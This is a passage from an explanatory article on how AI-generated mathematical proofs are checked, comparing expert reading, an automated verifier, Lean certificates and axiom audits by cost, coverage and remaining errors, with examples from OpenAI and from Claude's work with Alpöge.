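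OpenAI also did not disclose how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, as the software developer Willison (2026) pointed out. This omission matters little for the correctness of results with a Lean certificate, since a valid proof remains valid however many attempts came before it, but it matters a lot for prose proofs, because a long search gives the verifier many chances to accept a false one. In October, when most main results had no Lean proof, OpenAI did give the number of problems it had tried.

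### Cost, coverage and remaining errors

| Check | Cost | Coverage so far | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Days or weeks of a specialist's time for a hard proof | A small part of the October release | Experts overlook errors and can't follow some manuscripts |
| OSVerify | Many model calls per proof | 11 OpenAI preprints | It misses errors that its first agent never proposes, and may flag harmless ones |
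| Lean certificate | Heavy computation and a long formalisation | All ten August results and about 42% of the main results in October | The formal statement may not match the theorem |
| Axiom audit | Very little once a Lean proof exists | Any Lean proof | It checks for hidden gaps but not for a wrong statement |

None of these checks except expert reading can establish that a result is new or that it credits the right people.

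Formally checking a proof can now take less time than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's system took about 88 hours to find the Navier-Stokes proof and 17 more to formalise and verify it. That was a large project by a company with enormous computing resources, and the 22 unfinished computer science problems show that formalisation doesn't always succeed.

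Expert time is harder to expand. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and nine mathematicians verified and explained the disproof. With nine mathematicians per result, checking the roughly 216 October results without a Lean proof would occupy a large part of the profession. A separately built verifier could help decide which results experts should read first.

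Some results are much easier to check because of their form. In July, Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be reversed. The counterexample is an explicit formula, so checking it is mostly calculation. Others verified it within a day in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

In August, Alpöge used Claude to produce a 108-page construction that would answer a question from 1947 about the six-dimensional sphere. Another mathematician has since formalised the proof in Lean. By November, experts considered the construction plausible, but they were still examining it.
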